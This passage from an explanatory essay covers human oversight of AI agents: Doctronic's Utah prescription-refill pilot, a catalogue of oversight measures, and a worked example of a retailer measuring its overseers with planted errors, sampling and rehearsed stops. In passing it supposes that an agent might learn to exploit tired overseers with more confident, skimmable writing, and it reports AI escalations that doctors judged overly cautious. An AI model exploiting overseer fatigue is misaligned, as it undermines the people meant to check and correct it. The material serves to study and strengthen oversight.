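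Agreement rates are also hard to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, when doctors still approved every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate.

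The second opinion could only raise the figure, because nobody sought one when the first doctor agreed with the AI. A fairer test would also send some of the agreed cases to a second doctor. Still, the second doctors sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so some of the first doctors' objections may have been needless. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations "overly cautious". Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more, which would save doctors' time but leave more renewals dependent on the AI's judgement.

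The state's summary of Legion's terms includes no test of the reviewing doctors. If the doctors tended to approve whatever the AI recommended, agreement would be high and the pilot would move on to less review. Adding a few invented patients whose renewals should be refused for known reasons would help reveal this.

It also matters who chooses the reviewers. Doctronic's own doctors supplied its results, though the state has begun an independent review. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it was live, and called for its suspension in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), emphasising that a licensed physician approved every renewal in the first phase. Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a doctor chosen by the board now oversees its reviews.

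About three months into Doctronic's pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team had found possible weaknesses when users tried to misuse the system, and the office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefit. Two large health systems have signed agreements for future pilots, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, identifies them as Intermountain and University of Utah Health.

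Detailed accounts from banks are harder to find. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* describes a McKinsey report in which one bank ran ten evaluations of its customer-onboarding process. The bank required at least 80% accuracy and 70% consistency, meaning how often the AI gave the same answer to the same input. The lowest published consistency was 72%, which passed even though more than one run in four gave a different answer. The retailer could use such inconsistency as a warning sign by having an agent work out each large refund twice and escalating the refund if the answers differ.

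### The inventory of measures

In their paper, Mitchell and colleagues sort possible remedies for poor oversight into six categories. They don't test any of the remedies, so the last column below draws on evidence from earlier sections.

| Category | Measures | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Deciding before seeing the AI's answer, choosing whether to see it, answering questions about one's reasoning, explicitly verifying risky steps | Trials with AI advice support the first two. The questions are untested, and people verify agents' commands poorly |
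| Decision design | Limits on what agents do alone, automated checks, reviewing related steps together, better interfaces | Tests on agents support automated checks. One new interface made people faster but hardly more accurate |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review time, overrides and requests for evidence, planting errors, auditing past decisions | Laboratory trials support planted targets in visual search. The other measures seem to lack trials with agents' overseers |
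| Training and exercises | Unaided practice, lessons in judging AI output, learning to notice one's own lapses | Indirect evidence for practice, and weak results for courses in large phishing trials |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, sharing long tasks between people | Experiments on long watches support breaks |
| Role design | Choosing overseers with the right expertise, separating them from those who gain from approval, rewarding careful work | A field experiment with pollution auditors supports separation and independent pay, as part of a package |

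Mitchell and colleagues say two of the monitoring measures are their own new proposals. One tracks whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The retailer could check how often overseers open the courier's record for a $900 refund compared with a $90 one. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which could mean the agent has learned to exploit tiredness. But cases late in a shift may be easier, so the retailer would have to compare similar refunds.

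They recommend combining measures, and point out that breaks, rotation, separate roles and audits don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, just as planted errors don't. The retailer should therefore put these measures in place before asking anyone to monitor their own attention.

### Counting what overseers miss

Two planted errors a day come to 60 in a 30-day month. If overseers catch 45 of them, the catch rate is 75%. The uncertainty around it comes from the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions:

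[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.75 and n = 60, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%.

The difference matters to the retailer. Suppose the monitor flags 83% of serious errors and overseers catch the same share of those as they do of planted ones. At a catch rate of 75%, about nine of the 24 serious errors each day would get through. At the two ends of the interval, it would be about 11 or seven. (Some of these would be refunds of more than $500, which overseers check anyway.)

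One month of tests also can't reliably reveal a decline. If the true catch rate fell from 75% to 60%, comparing two months with 60 planted errors each would show no statistically significant fall more than half the time. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take nearly 290 planted errors. The retailer could combine several months of results, or plant more errors for a while after a change in staffing or software.

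The interval accounts only for random variation, not for whether planted errors resemble real ones. An average can also hide a weakness. Overseers who catch all 30 inflated amounts but only 15 of 30 fraudulent stories also score 75%. The retailer should therefore report the catch rate for each kind of error. It should also report how often overseers refuse sound refunds, because overseers who refused every refund would score 100%.

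Random later review can find problems that nobody thought to plant. If overseers read a random 2% of actions and a fault has affected 50 of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 = 64%.

But the reviewer also has to recognise the fault. If they recognise 75% of the faulty actions they read, the chance of finding at least one falls to 53%. To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of the 50, the retailer would have to read about 5.8% of actions, nearly three times as many.

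A 2% sample would include only one in 50 isolated errors, so it is more useful for checking the overall error rate than for catching individual ones. In a week, overseers would read 3,360 actions, which would contain three or four serious errors on average. If they found three, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.02% and 0.26%, even if they recognised every error they read. Confirming that the rate was close to 0.1% would take months of samples.

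### Review time, overrides and rehearsed stops

The retailer can collect some measures without planting anything. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that don't get longer for more complicated cases. If overseers spend 40 seconds on a $600 refund for one jacket and 40 seconds on a $600 refund for six items with a dozen emails, they probably aren't reading the emails. Review time can also fall because people have learned where to look, so a fall is only a reason to investigate.

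The override rate is the share of an agent's proposals that overseers refuse or change. If it falls, the agents may have improved or the overseers may have stopped objecting. Planted errors can help distinguish these explanations because the retailer controls how hard the errors are to spot.

| Override rate | Catch rate for planted errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | The agents have improved |
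| Falls | Falls | The overseers are checking less carefully |
| Rises | Steady | The agents have got worse, or the overseers have become too cautious |
| Steady | Falls | The overseers are missing more, perhaps as the agents get worse |

A high override rate doesn't prove that the agents are bad either, as the disagreements between Doctronic's reviewers illustrate.

The retailer rehearses a stop by planting a series of identical refund errors and measuring the full stop time, from the first error until its payment system would send no more money. At the $2,000 an hour used earlier, blocking real payments from all fifty agents for ten minutes costs about $333 in delays, so the retailer might usually rehearse with one agent and rehearse with all fifty twice a year.

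Rehearsals can give false confidence if everyone knows when to expect them. A team that stops the agents in two minutes on a Tuesday afternoon may take an hour on a public holiday. Twelve successful monthly rehearsals would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%. The retailer should hold rehearsals at varied times and look at the slowest response, since an average can obscure a rehearsal when nobody answered the phone.

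### Surveillance and working to the measure

Together, these measures would record which documents each overseer opens, how long they take and what they miss. This is far more surveillance than planted errors alone would involve, and Mitchell and colleagues leave open how to balance it against the benefits.

The retailer has both an ethical and a statistical reason not to judge individuals by one month's results. Covering two places around the clock takes about ten people, so each would get only about six planted errors a month. Someone who catches 75% in the long run would catch three or fewer in about one month in six. Someone who catches only half in the long run would look excellent in about one month in nine, catching five or six.

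Managers could see monthly results for the team, while each overseer sees their own. If someone catches only 18 of 36 planted errors over six months, bad luck is very unlikely to be the reason, and a trainer should find out why. The retailer could delete older records and agree with staff in advance not to use the results for pay or promotion, though it might still have to move someone who kept missing errors to other work.

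Overseers can also meet a target without reviewing cases carefully. If managers question approvals that take less than ten seconds, an overseer can leave the case open while reading something else. If managers expect a 2% override rate, the overseer can refuse a few refunds at random. Planted errors are harder to game, but overseers may learn to recognise them.

The retailer therefore needs a measure that overseers can't easily influence. Its accountants could compare a month's refunds with the goods that came back to the warehouse, and trace each unexplained payment to the person who approved it. If the catch rate for planted errors rises but losses from unexplained payments don't fall, overseers may just be getting better at spotting the tests.

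### What does all this cost?

Pan cites an estimate that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of a banking agent's variable running costs. The estimate comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), which attributes another 20 to 25% to tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). McKinsey doesn't say how many banks or agents the estimate covers or how it measured the costs. The articles in The Business Times and The Tribune take the figure from McKinsey, so they don't independently confirm it.

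Oversight can account for a large share of a task's cost without being expensive. If a task costs $3 in oversight and $1 in tokens, oversight accounts for 75%. If the price of tokens then halves, the share rises to 86%, although the cost of oversight hasn't changed. The share also leaves out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, and the total cost per customer still falls from $50–150 to $10–30.

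In its Quarterly, McKinsey separately attributes about 60% of an agentic task's cost to refining answers, which means checking, repairing and rechecking the first attempt. Software can do some of that work, so the 60% isn't another estimate of what people cost and shouldn't be added to the 70 to 75%.

The retailer's two overseers cost $60 an hour, or $1,440 a day. Reading every action would cost about $6,000 a day. With a catch rate of 75%, the arrangement stops about 15 serious errors a day, so it pays for its staff if a typical serious error would cost the retailer more than about $96. This estimate excludes the cost of the monitor and the benefit of stopping a fault early when it affects all fifty agents.

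McKinsey suggests checking samples instead of every output as one way to save, but cautions that banks also have to consider compliance. Pan adds that a bank may need to keep a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if its overseers rarely intervene. The retailer has fewer such duties and could drop a check that never changes anything, but only after a test with planted errors showed that the overseers would have noticed a problem.

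McKinsey expects some workflows to need less human oversight as agents become more reliable. Mitchell and colleagues argue against the stronger claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight obsolete. They say this claim relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always make some mistakes.

Better agents wouldn't automatically make oversight cheaper for the retailer. If serious errors became ten times rarer, overseers would still have 20 large refunds and four false alarms to review every hour. The arrangement would cost nearly the same but stop only 1.5 errors a day, so each error stopped would have to save about $960 for the arrangement to break even. The retailer could raise the threshold for prior approval from $500 to about $5,600, where a one-minute check would again pay for itself. But it would first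 need evidence that the agents had improved. Overseers would have to read about 10,000 randomly sampled actions, or three weeks' worth, without finding a serious error to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.03%.
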